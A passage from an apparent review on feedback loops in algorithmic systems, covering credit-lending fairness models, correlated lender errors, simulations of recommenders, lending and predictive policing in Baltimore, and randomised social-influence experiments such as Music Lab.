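Bouyamourn and Tolbert assume the inflated belief and suggest poor credit data as a plausible source. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that lenders in US credit markets face more uncertainty in assessing the default risk of historically under-served groups. This makes errors about these groups more likely, but a bank can be uncertain without exaggerating the risk. Bouyamourn and Tolbert also cite earlier research in which African-American and Hispanic borrowers were concentrated at high-risk lenders even when their credit records were relatively clean. The trap would produce this pattern, but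 so could other causes, such as where subprime lenders advertise.

### Approvals that lower a group's credit scores

These models might suggest that a lender in doubt should simply approve more people. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, show that this can harm the group that the lender wants to help. In their model, a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. The change in a group's mean score is

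Δμ = Σ π(*x*) τ(*x*) Δ(*x*)

μ is the group's mean score. For each score *x*, π(*x*) is the share of the group with that score, τ(*x*) is the chance that a bank approves a person with that score for a loan, and Δ(*x*) is the average change in score that the loan brings. The sum runs over all scores.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 20 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 80. A loan then raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above 80 per cent. The bank earns $100 or loses $900, as before, so it profits on average only if that chance is above 90 per cent. The table divides a group of 100 people into five classes of 20 by their chance of repayment. It shows what happens as the bank extends loans to more classes.

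| Lowest chance of repayment that the bank accepts | Share of the group approved | Change in the group's mean score | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | +3 | $1,000 |
| 85% | 40% | +4 | $0 |
| 75% | 60% | +3 | −$3,000 |
| 65% | 80% | 0 | −$8,000 |
| 55% | 100% | −5 | −$15,000 |

A bank that wants only profit stops at the first row of the table. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank never lowers a group's mean score if a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable than to raise the borrower's expected score. But the bank may approve fewer people than would be best for the group. In this example, giving up $1,000 of profit produces the largest possible rise in the mean score. Liu and colleagues propose that the bank maximise the group's improvement within a fixed limit on lost profit.

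Common fairness rules aren't designed to meet this target. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal approval rates for different groups. If the bank approves 90 per cent of a much larger group and has to match that rate in this one, the mean score here falls by 2.5 points. Small groups are at greater risk of this, because the bank loses less by lending too freely to a few people than by refusing many profitable customers in the larger group. Another rule, equality of opportunity, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. It can also lower a group's mean score, and in some cases it makes the bank approve fewer members of a disadvantaged group than it would without any rule.

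An early skew against the group strengthens the case for fairness rules. If the bank underestimates the group's scores, it approves too few of its members, so it can lend more to them before the harm starts. Whether a fairness rule helps therefore depends on whether the bank's first estimates were accurate, which selective labels make hard to check.

Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal has no effect on a person's score on average. The harm from wrong refusals appears in their model only as a widening gap between groups. They also model only one round of lending, because over longer periods other economic changes may matter more than the bank's decisions. The model therefore describes how one round changes the next round's applicants, but it doesn't show that the damage compounds.

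That would require a lower score to lead to further defaults. Duarte and Fonseca (2026) found in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* that it does for some people. They used a rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. An extra inquiry just outside that window counts separately and lowers the score by an average of five points, although nothing else in the credit report changes. This raised the default rate over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points among consumers with earlier negative marks on their records, but had no effect among those with clean records.

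To use Liu and colleagues' target, a bank also has to know how loans change later scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method for when this relationship is unknown. The method replaces a strong assumption with evidence by estimating the later effects from historical data on people whom an existing model assessed. But if that model refused an entire group, there are no past loans to that group to estimate from.

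### Whether a competitor would find the neglected borrowers

Competition can correct these errors, but how well it does so depends on whether lenders make the same mistakes. If one lender ignores a group that repays 95 per cent of its loans, another can make $50 a loan by serving it. Suppose that three lenders each wrongly refuse 20 per cent of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, only 0.8 per cent of good borrowers (0.2³) can't get a loan from any of them. If the lenders buy the same data and use similar models, they may all refuse the same 20 per cent.

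*Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2026) studies correlated errors of this kind. It compares them with independent errors while holding each lender's accuracy constant for a given level of screening, according to *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* (Nordqvist, 2026). Independent errors produce a fairly smooth range of services and interest rates, but correlated errors divide the market into three segments.

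*Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2025), an earlier paper by the same economists, models this mechanism. Borrowers are good or bad and differ in opacity, or how hard they are to assess. Lenders can pay for more precise screening. In one version, a lender with a precision of 0.2 correctly judges everyone whose opacity is below 0.6, and a lender with a precision of 0.6 correctly judges everyone below 0.8. The less precise lender therefore misjudges everyone the more precise lender misjudges. For example, both make the same mistake about a good borrower with an opacity of 0.9.

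The market has three segments. In the first, lenders offer a single low rate after basic screening. In the second, lenders pay for precise screening and charge more for borrowers who are harder to assess. In the third, some lenders charge the highest rate without screening, and the good borrowers who are hardest to assess pay it.

The high rate reflects the applicants whom other lenders have already turned away. Suppose that 90 of 100 applicants are good and repay in full, while the other 10 repay nothing. A lender that accepted everyone would break even at an interest rate of 11 per cent. Now suppose that a first lender screens them and refuses 8 of the bad applicants, but also wrongly refuses 18 good ones. A competitor that accepts all 26 is repaid by only 18, so it needs an interest rate of 44 per cent to break even. The 18 good borrowers have to pay that rate because the competitor can't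 tell them apart from the bad ones.

The objection is partly right. Nordqvist reports that in the baseline model all borrowers eventually get some credit, which counts against the idea that a shared error shuts people out completely. But the average borrower may pay more when errors are correlated, even if rates fall for a given level of screening, because more lending moves to expensive segments. The outcome feedback loop could then make the high rates appear justified.

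Farboodi and colleagues' 2025 model covers only one round of lending, so it can't show whether lenders would learn about these borrowers over time and lower their rates. *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards* (Fishman, Parker and Straub, 2020) models several rounds and finds that competition can prolong the problem. When one bank screens more tightly, the future pool of borrowers gets worse for every bank, which gives all of them more reason to screen tightly later. *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* reports evidence from actual car loans that more competition is associated with higher prices in markets with high-risk borrowers. This association fits the theory but doesn't establish that competition caused the higher prices.

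A competitor helps neglected borrowers more if it has different information. *Building Credit at Your Doorstep* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2026) describes how orders on a delivery app can help predict the creditworthiness of people without a traditional credit history. In the 2025 model, new entrants that can cheaply assess the most opaque borrowers take customers from the lenders that don't screen, which then lower their rates for the people who remain. But if the new technology mainly makes fairly transparent borrowers cheaper to assess, the most opaque borrowers may gain or lose. The number of competing lenders is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will correct an early skew. An investigator would also need to know whether those lenders rely on the same data and refuse the same people.

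### Exploration and who pays for it

If no competitor supplies the missing evidence, a lender can collect it through exploration, most simply by approving a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse. Other lenders try to estimate the missing outcomes statistically, a practice called reject inference, but exploration shows whether applicants actually repay. The lender should record each applicant's chance of approval so that it can weight the results correctly later, much as Ensign and colleagues' filter did for police patrols.

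Random approvals can produce data slowly. If a district sends fifty applications a year and the lender approves 5 per cent of them at random, it makes two or three such loans a year and needs forty years to reach a hundred. Approving a larger share at random produces data faster but puts more money at risk.

In the ten-loan example, suppose that half of all new groups are good and repay 95 per cent of their loans, while the other half repay 85 per cent. A group that defaults on two or more of its ten loans has about a 16 per cent chance of being good (8.6/(8.6 + 45.6)). Each further loan to such a group therefore loses an average of $34, and a trial of 100 loans loses about $3,400. If the trial always identifies the good groups, the lender gains an average of $8 for each later loan it could make to a group it has tried. It recovers the $3,400 after about 430 such loans, which takes more than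 eight years at fifty loans a year. A lender that needs profits sooner may knowingly leave the error in place.

Being patient at the start is cheaper. The lender could drop a group only if its record would be very unlikely for a group at the break-even rate of 90 per cent. A group at that rate has four or more defaults in ten loans only about 1 per cent of the time. If the lender uses four defaults as the cutoff, its chance of wrongly dropping the 95 per cent group after ten loans falls from 8.6 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But its chance of continuing with the 85 per cent group rises from 54 per cent to 95 per cent, which adds about $200 to its expected losses over the next ten loans.

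Trial loans also harm some borrowers. If the lender makes 100 loans in the 85 per cent group, 15 people default. Under the credit-score changes assumed earlier, each of them loses 80 points, while the 85 who repay gain 20 each. The group's mean score rises by 5 points, but the people whose defaults supplied the evidence are worse off. A lender can limit this harm with smaller loans or easier repayment terms, although the results will then be weaker evidence of how people would handle its ordinary loans.

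A lender can also share the cost by asking borrowers for a deposit. Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2026), in *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*, found that requiring a deposit reduced the number of borrowers but substantially improved repayment and the lender's profits. Among borrowers with the same observable risk, those who accepted a loan with a deposit repaid at higher rates. Deposits make exploration cheaper but create a new selection problem, because the lender still has no repayment records for people who were unwilling or unable to pay one.

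A lender may also be reluctant to explore because its rivals benefit from what it learns. Once it has shown that a neglected group repays, another bank can offer the same borrowers a lower rate without having paid for the trial. *BigTech-Bank Collaborations in the Lending Market* models an arrangement in which large technology companies, which are better at screening, lend to risky borrowers first and then sell the credit histories to banks, which can raise money more cheaply. The sale pays the first lender for the information it produced. In Bouyamourn and Tolbert's model, whoever funds the subsidy pays instead, and in return minority borrowers get lower interest rates that last after the subsidy ends.

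## Simulations of recommendation, lending and policing

The proofs about urns, banks and patrols mostly follow one feedback loop through a simple population, because the algebra soon becomes unmanageable in more complex cases. A simulation uses a program instead of algebra, so it can run several loops at once. Researchers create a population, often from real data, and let a model make decisions about it. They then change the people or the records by fixed rules, retrain the model and repeat for as many rounds as they like. Running the same population with the loop switched off gives them an independent baseline.

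Researchers who build these simulations have to specify how people choose films, react to being refused a loan or report a crime, and often nobody has measured this. Unlike a proof, a simulation also covers only the settings that someone ran.

### Recommenders that retrain on choices they influenced

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users who each picked one item per round from a ranked list, with ten new items arriving every round. Each user had a fixed liking for every item and knew about 98 per cent of it in advance. Users multiplied this known liking by a factor that got smaller further down the list, and picked the item with the highest result. A user would pick the tenth item over the first only if their known liking for it was more than six times as great.

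Chaney and colleagues trained four common kinds of recommender, either once or after every round, and compared them with an ideal one that ranked items by users' true preferences. They measured sameness by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had picked by the number either had picked. After a single training, sameness rose slightly above its level under the ideal recommender and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, sameness kept rising, with no benefit to users. The users who got the least value from their choices tended to be those who had become most like the user they were paired with. The researchers suggest that these users may have unusual tastes, which a simplified model of preferences describes badly.

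*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started from a million real ratings by 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens. Three algorithms each recommended films to simulated users over 20 rounds, and the probability that a user accepted a film depended only on its place in the list. Under all three algorithms, the average popularity of the recommended films rose and their variety fell. Women, who had supplied a quarter of the ratings, moved further from their original mix of genres than men did, and towards the mix of the whole population.

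Mansoury and colleagues acknowledge that the drift describes the simulated women's profiles rather than their tastes, since the women couldn't turn down a film because they disliked it. Chaney and colleagues point out that the MovieLens ratings used as starting data already reflect an earlier feedback loop, because MovieLens itself recommends films with a similar type of algorithm. Still, recommendations narrowed both when users relied partly on their own taste and when they followed only the ranking. Together, the two simulations are stronger evidence than either alone that recommendations narrow when developers keep retraining the system.

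### Platforms that lose one group of users

Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform on which one group shrank to 8.9 per cent of users. On a scale from 0 to 1, interest in the featured item averaged 0.3 in that group and 0.7 in the other. Only users whose predicted interest was above 0.5 got a recommendation and stayed. Given the assumed spread of interests, about 9 per cent of the shrinking group and 91 per cent of the other would exceed that threshold.

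The cutoff alone was enough to cause the second group's decline, even without the rule for replacing users, which favoured the larger group. If newcomers had always come equally from both groups, the second group would still have ended up with about 9 per cent of the platform's users.

In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) ran a version with much more similar groups. Users in one group had a 50 per cent chance of getting a recommendation, and users in the other had a 40 per cent chance. The platform again drifted from near balance to domination by one group, but here only because newcomers resembled the users who were already there. If users face those odds afresh in every round and newcomers come equally from both groups, the less interested group settles at about 45 per cent of the platform. Recruiting equally from both groups would therefore prevent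 the decline in this version, but not in the earlier one.

Both papers also let recommendations change what users want. In the rule that De Pasquale and colleagues use, a user's opinion *x* lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation *r* pulls it part of the way:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)*x*ₜ + α*r*ₜ

The platform sets *r* to 1 for anyone above one half and to 0 for everyone else. Suppose α is 0.1 and two users start at 0.52 and 0.48. After ten rounds they are at 0.83 and 0.17, so the gap between them has grown from 0.04 to about 0.67.

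De Pasquale and colleagues found that random recommendations reduced this polarisation but also reduced engagement. Even if a fifth of recommendations are random, the formula still puts users who stay above the midpoint at about 0.9 on average, and those who stay below it at about 0.1. The loss of engagement follows from the assumption that people engage most with content they agree with, and the researchers note that real users also engage with things that enrage them.

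Some simulated results nearly restate an assumption. Pagan and colleagues tested the outcome feedback loop by assuming that recommending an item raises the chance of a click by 20 per cent and that withholding it lowers the chance by the same amount. After about 10,000 steps, the model overestimated the first group's interest by about 0.2 and underestimated the second group's by about the same amount. The simulation shows that retraining builds such an effect into the model, but the size of the error can't be used to estimate errors on real platforms.

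### Lending rules over many rounds

Liu and colleagues' model of credit scores followed one round of lending. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues extended it to many rounds in a simulation that Srinivasan (2020) describes in *ML-fairness-gym*. They compared a bank that only maximised profit with one that also followed equality of opportunity, a rule requiring equal approval rates across groups for applicants who would repay. To meet this rule, the second bank sometimes accepted lower scores from the group that started with worse credit. More of those borrowers defaulted, and the credit gap between the groups grew wider than under the first bank. The group also received far more loans, so whether the rule hurt its members depends on whether we measure credit scores or loans.

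The simulation also showed that yearly audits can miss unequal treatment, because a bank can treat two groups equally in each year but unequally overall. Suppose it approves 50 per cent of good applicants from both groups in a cautious first year and 90 per cent in a generous second year. If one group sends 100 good applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, the bank approves 80 per cent of them overall. If the other group sends 300 and then 100, the bank approves 60 per cent.

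She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, built a tool to find out which design choices matter most over time. For lending, they varied five settings:

- the bank's rule, which was either profit or equality of opportunity;
- how cautiously the bank lends;
- how many points a borrower gains by repaying;
- how many points a borrower loses by defaulting;
- how the changes in scores vary around these amounts.

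The values they chose give 2 × 8 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 768 combinations. They simulated each combination repeatedly until its average was stable, which took 6,844 runs. They then fitted a regression to see which settings best explained the growth of the gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants. A developer can save time by testing a sample in which every trio of values appears at least once. For lending, this cut the number of combinations to 135 and left the ranking of the settings almost unchanged.

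The bank's rule explained about 77 per cent of the variation. The bank's caution, on its own and in combination with the rule, explained another 17 per cent. The gap grew most when a bank combined equality of opportunity with relatively lenient lending, and it grew slightly more when borrowers lost more points for a default. When the bank maximised profit, the other settings hardly mattered.

The measure in this analysis is the largest gap at any time minus the gap at launch, so a lower score doesn't show that the profit-maximising bank was fairer. A profit-maximising bank whose approval rates differ by 20 percentage points every year would score 0, while an equal-opportunity bank whose gap grows from 2 points to 8 would score 6, even though its gap is smaller throughout. Although the analysis doesn't identify the fairest system, it does identify which settings can make a system that is fair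 at launch less fair later.

### Applicants who stop applying

Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, added the sampling feedback loop to a lending simulation. Each applicant could see the results of ten neighbours, eight of them from the same group. Applicants who would have repaid left if the bank refused them twice in a row. Applicants also left if the bank refused them and, among their neighbours, refused their own group more often than the other group. People whom the bank correctly judged unable to repay left as well.

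With no fairness rule, 70 per cent of applicants remained in the second round, and the share remaining was 27 percentage points lower in the disadvantaged group. The bank then looked fairer than in a run where everyone stayed, because many of the people it had treated badly were no longer counted. An auditor who sees a gap shrink therefore has to check how many people from each group are still applying.

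The table shows the simulation after five rounds. The unfairness score measures how far the groups' outcomes have diverged over time, and zero is perfectly fair.

| Bank's rule | Unfairness score | Applicants remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 0.24 | 15% |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.33 | 22% |
| Demographic parity (equal approval rates) | 0.61 | 18% |
| Rule that plans for later rounds | 0.05 | 24% |

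The last rule requires that an applicant's chance of approval at a chosen future date not depend on their group. Its score was nearly the same whether or not applicants could leave, while the scores of the other three rules changed. But part of the divergence between the groups comes directly from the program, which adds 1.0 to one group's features and only 0.2 to the other's in every round, whatever the bank decides. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how departures affect a fairness score than of how fast a real gap would grow.

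### Three ways of placing patrols in Baltimore

Ensign and colleagues proved that patrol software can send every officer to the area with slightly more crime, but their urn model has only two areas and constant crime rates. Semsar and colleagues used real crime records from Baltimore, where the locations of crime shift over time. They also compared PredPol with hot spots policing, the older practice that such software replaces, in which analysts map past crimes and send officers to the places with the highest concentration.

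They modeled hot spots policing with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hill on the map at every recorded crime and adds the hills together. A short-term map used the past month's crimes, and a long-term map used at least a year's. PredPol adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby above a lasting background rate, so recent crimes count for more.

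The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Each day, one of the systems placed the officers, and the simulation then replayed the crimes in the city's records. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers had a 75 per cent chance. The detected crimes went into the data for the next day's placement.

Semsar and colleagues ran 20 simulations in each of eight settings, which combined three variables. The city had either 40 or 400 officers. The systems received only detected crimes, or also received residents' reports of a random 40 per cent of all crimes. The records covered either every type of crime or only aggravated assaults.

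They measured fairness in four ways. Two measures compared Black and White neighbourhoods, one by their average share of the police and the other by the ratio of police share to crime share. The other two applied the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to the number of officers in each neighbourhood and to each neighbourhood's ratio of police to crime. They measured accuracy as the proportion of crimes detected.

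PredPol performed best on average over the 300 days. It was the most accurate system in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in five settings by police share and in six by the police-to-crime ratio, and the lowest inequality between neighbourhoods in six. Its trends were less favourable, and the next table counts the settings in which each gap widened during the simulation.

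| Gap | PredPol | Short-term map | Long-term map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in police share | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police-to-crime ratio | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Inequality between neighbourhoods, on both measures | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

PredPol also had the fastest trend in most settings on three of the four measures. The fourth, the racial gap in police share, usually changed fastest under the short-term map. The paper ranks trends by steepness in either direction, so a racial gap that closes quickly also counts as fast. This ranking method doesn't affect the result for neighbourhoods, where inequality under PredPol rose in every setting.

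A system can have the best average and the worst trend if it starts well ahead. Suppose one system's fairness gap starts at 2 points and grows by 1 point a year, while another's starts at 5 and grows by half a point. The first is fairer for six years. On the last day, the long-term map detected the most crime in six of the eight settings, so PredPol's lead in accuracy may already have been fading. A city that evaluates such software in a short trial could choose the system that later becomes less fair.

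### Why the racial gap sometimes narrowed

Semsar and colleagues found that the racial gap in Baltimore shrank when patrols had started concentrated in one racial group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's. For example, if Black neighbourhoods begin with a police share 4 points higher than White ones, and the difference then goes to 2, 0 and −2, the size of the gap is 4, 2, 0 and 2. An auditor who stopped at the third measurement would report that the gap had corrected itself, although patrols had been moving in one direction the whole time.

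The researchers expect many of the narrowing gaps to widen again in a longer run. They didn't extend the simulation to check, because changes in actual crime would have become harder to separate from the effects of the feedback loop. That problem already exists within the 300 days. None of the eight settings gave the systems a record of every crime regardless of where officers were. Comparing the other runs with such a baseline would show how much of each trend came from the loop and how much from other causes, such as the change of seasons.

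The direction of the shift depended on which crimes PredPol used as data. When it used only aggravated assaults, patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all types of crime, they moved towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. The neighbourhoods it most often over-policed in that case included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White, but also Sandtown-Winchester, which is mostly Black. Someone who knew only that a city used PredPol couldn't have predicted which residents would get the extra patrols.

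These results rest on several simplifications. The program treats the city's records as a complete list of crimes, so any bias in what police recorded before 2019 becomes part of the truth that the systems try to match. It also assumes that residents report crimes at the same rate in every neighbourhood and that patrols never deter anyone.

She and her colleagues simulated patrols under different assumptions, using synthetic crimes and 105 combinations of settings. Their measure of unequal policing between districts rose from an average of 0.7 per cent at the start to 21.5 per cent at the end. The share of crimes discovered outside the predicted hot spots explained 69 per cent of the variation, and inequality grew less when this share was higher. This agrees with the urn model, in which residents' reports limit the runaway effect.

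At least with PredPol, patrols therefore still become more concentrated when the simulation covers a whole city instead of two areas and uses real crime records instead of constant crime rates. This happens less reliably with other systems, since inequality between neighbourhoods rose in only three of eight settings under the long-term map. In the citywide simulations, the racial gap doesn't grow steadily or keep a fixed direction.

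### When agreement between simulations is weak evidence

She and her colleagues support their lending results by noting that the results match Liu and colleagues' theory, in which fairness rules can backfire. But their simulation uses the same credit data as Liu and colleagues and a similar rule for how loans change scores. The match therefore suggests that the program works correctly, but it adds little evidence about real borrowers. Dankloff and colleagues' simulation is a somewhat better check because it uses different, synthetic data. In that simulation, equality of opportunity also led to more long-term unfairness than no fairness rule.

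A different assumption about motivation can reverse the result. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports on a 2020 paper that considers two ways people may react to approval. Approval can help them become better qualified later, or it can reduce their motivation to improve. The researchers found that a fairness rule helps in the long run only if the first effect is stronger, so simulating just one of these reactions determines in advance whether the rule will appear to help.

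Testing the simulations directly would mean deploying a lending system under every combination of settings and waiting to see whom it harmed, which She and colleagues call ethically questionable. They suggest that developers instead monitor a system after launch and correct the simulation where it differs from reality. A lender could, for example, replace the assumed score drop of 16 to 40 points per default with the average drop among its own borrowers. It would also have to track rejected applicants to see how rejection affects their scores.

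## Randomised experiments with people

Simulated users follow whatever rule a programmer gives them. To learn how real people respond to an early lead, researchers need more than the history of one market. If a song leads the chart in its first week and still leads a year later, the early lead may have caused the later success, or the song may be better than the others.

Researchers can separate these explanations by running parallel copies of one market. They offer the same items, such as songs, in every copy and assign people to copies at random, so neither the items nor the audiences differ systematically. The first few choices still vary by chance. If a song then becomes a hit in one copy and fails in another, its quality can't be the reason. Another copy, in which nobody sees anyone else's choices, serves as a baseline by showing what people choose independently.

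### Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built such copies on a website called Music Lab. They offered 48 songs by obscure bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site popular with American teenagers. A student-radio DJ and a music editor had checked the list of bands and recognised none of them. Each visitor picked a song from a menu, rated it while it played and could then download it.

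The researchers ran two experiments with the same songs. In each, they sent a fifth of the participants to an independent world without download counts and a tenth to each of eight worlds with counts. Each of these eight worlds had about 700 participants, who saw only their own world's download counts, which started at zero. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In experiment 2, the worlds with counts listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The researchers measured a song's appeal by its share of downloads in the independent world.

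Visible counts made success more unequal in all eight worlds of each experiment. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which later repeated Music Lab with language models, recalculated the human results for comparison. Without counts, the Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares was about 0.19, where 0 means equal shares. Counts raised it by 0.15 in experiment 1 and by 0.31 in experiment 2.

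Salganik and his co-authors also measured unpredictability. For each song, they averaged the difference in its market share between every pair of worlds. For example, a song with 2 per cent of the downloads in one world and 5 per cent in another differs by three points. Some difference would arise by chance even if people ignored the counts, so the researchers also split the independent world into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves. In both experiments, the worlds with counts differed from one another more than the halves did, and the difference was larger in experiment 2.

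Salganik and colleagues found that the most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

Hashemi and colleagues also compared how well a song's appeal and its share of downloads among the first 30 participants in the same world predicted its success. They measured this by correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

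| Measure | Experiment 1 (random order) | Experiment 2 (ordered by downloads) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the first 30 participants' choices with all later choices | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of appeal with success in the worlds with counts | 0.74 | 0.56 |

When the order was random, a song's appeal predicted its later downloads much better than the first 30 people's choices did. The reverse was true when downloads determined the order. Part of each correlation in the first row arises because good songs attract both early and late listeners. But that was also true in experiment 1, where the correlation was only 0.32, so shared taste probably doesn't account for most of the 0.72.

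The order of the songs may explain much of the effect. Hashemi and colleagues found that people in the independent world of experiment 2 strongly preferred songs near the top of the list, although the order there was random. An early lead in the other worlds therefore gave a song a better position as well as a higher count. A website's operator can control a popular song's position, but not people's opinion of it.

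The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one or the other. Women made up 36 per cent of participants in the first and 74 per cent in the second. Salganik and colleagues doubted that this difference had much effect on the findings.

### One random vote

On a real platform, researchers can slightly change the ratings of random items, since they can't run several copies of the site. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this in *Social influence bias* (2013), on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some comments an up-vote and others a down-vote. Good and bad comments were equally likely to get either one, so any later difference in average scores had to come from the planted votes.

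Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the up-votes raised comments' final scores by 25 per cent. The down-votes had no such effect on average because some users corrected an undeserved down-vote by voting the comment up, while others joined in voting it down, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. An auditor who looked only at average scores would conclude that the down-votes had done nothing, even though some comments had gained from them and others had lost.

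The researchers followed the same users over time and found that planted votes changed the proportion of up-votes cast by similar groups of users. They found little evidence that the planted votes attracted different types of people, such as more generous voters. At least part of the effect therefore came from a change in people's opinions, or in the opinions they were willing to express.

This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, where bad first impressions are the ones that last, probably because users can still read a comment with a down-vote and disagree with its score. An undeserved up-vote has no equivalent of a loan default to expose the mistake.

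The 25 per cent is a difference in final scores. It shows that the effect of one early vote persisted, but it doesn't show that the effect kept growing.

### Small gifts and awards

In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues compared larger and smaller early advantages on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They randomly gave zero, one or four donations to projects that had not yet received any money. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that projects given four donations went on to collect 8.16 times as many donations as projects given none, but only 1.91 times as many as projects given one. Chance could explain the difference between projects given one donation and those given four.

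The first donation therefore multiplied later donations by about 4.3 (8.16/1.91), while the next three together less than doubled them. If donors had followed the proportional rule of the Pólya urn, a lead of 4 to 1 would on average have stayed at 4 to 1, but it shrank to about 2 to 1. The researchers also found no difference in how many projects reached their funding goals, the result that matters most to the people running the projects.

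In the same study, researchers gave zero, one or four positive ratings to well-written product reviews on the website Epinions. Reviews given four ratings later received 1.19 times as many positive ratings as reviews given none, but slightly fewer than reviews given one. An early advantage can therefore have a large effect in one setting and little in another, even when the experimental design is the same.

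Awards on Wikipedia had a strong effect, but the reason for it is less clear. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) gave awards to a random selection of the site's most productive 1 per cent of contributors. The recipients became six times more likely than a control group to get further awards from other members. They also became 60 per cent more productive, so they may have earned some of those awards. In that case, the first award worked partly through an individual feedback loop, in which recipients did more work and got more awards for it. Someone who examined the later awards without knowing about the random ones could conclude that the recipients deserved them.

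### Crowds that recover from a false lead

An early lead can influence later choices and still fade. Van de Rijt gives a condition for when it lasts. Suppose people choose between options A and B, and most would choose B if they couldn't see anyone else's choice. A can keep its misleading lead only if the share of people who now choose A is at least as large as the share who chose it before.

Suppose 15 per cent of people prefer A, but by chance 95 per cent of the first participants choose it. If later participants give equal weight to their own taste and to A's popularity, they choose A (15 + 95)/2 = 55 per cent of the time. This lowers A's overall share, so the next people choose A less often, and so on. The decline stops only when the chance of choosing A equals its share, which happens where (15 + *x*)/2 = *x*, or *x* = 15. A's share therefore ends up where it would have been without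 any influence, even though popularity affected every later decision.

People in well-known experiments on conformity were usually too independent to meet van de Rijt's condition. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with the actors 37 per cent of the time, but this fell to 9 per cent when one other person gave the right answer. If each participant's answer had influenced the next, the error would soon have died out.

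Van de Rijt applied a similar test to Music Lab. He divided the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared the ranking of songs in each half with their ranking by appeal. The later half matched appeal more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds that displayed download counts. Hashemi and colleagues calculated that the average correlation with appeal rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.77 in the later half in experiment 1, and from 0.58 to 0.66 in experiment 2. They also found a closer match in 15 of the 16 worlds, but they used the same data and test, so their result confirms Van de Rijt's calculation without adding a new case.

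Even if people had ignored the counts, the correlation wouldn't have been perfect, because each world had few downloads per song. Van de Rijt estimated that it would have been 0.79 in the later half of experiment 1 and 0.75 in the later half of experiment 2. Self-correction was therefore almost complete in the first experiment but less so in the second, where popular songs also got the best positions. The one exception was a world in experiment 2 where a song that did poorly elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that led in every other world.

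Counts may even have helped people find good music. Participants listened to fewer than four songs on average, and van de Rijt suggests that the first arrivals missed many of the best songs because they had no guidance. Later arrivals could start with those that others had liked.

These results don't contradict the original finding, because a ranking can recover while the gaps between songs remain too large. Suppose two songs have 3 and 2 per cent of downloads in the independent world, but 9 and 1 per cent in a world with counts. The order is correct, but the first song now has nine times as many downloads as the second, rather than one and a half times. Salganik and colleagues found that inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable by the end of both experiments. Van de Rijt accepts that social influence exaggerates differences in success and disputes only that it keeps worse options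 ahead of better ones. An audit that checks only the order of items could therefore pass a system that gives one of them far too large a share.

In a 2008 follow-up to Music Lab, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' download counts after a start-up period, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom of the list with the lowest count. Van de Rijt examined the 20 pairs of songs in which this put the less appealing song ahead. In every pair, the more appealing song gained ground, but the recovery was incomplete when the experiment ended. In one world, later participants downloaded the best song only 75 times and the worst song 74 times.

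### When the leader is all that people can see

To find out whether such recoveries are eventually complete, van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people. They made seven choices between pairs of options, such as two pieces of music or two proposals for protecting the environment. In a control group, 31 to 41 per cent of people chose the less appealing option, A, over the other, B, depending on the pair. Another group saw false counts that gave A about 93 per cent of earlier choices, for example 110 to 8. The first hundred people in this group chose A about half the time, but later ones chose it less, and B won in all seven cases.

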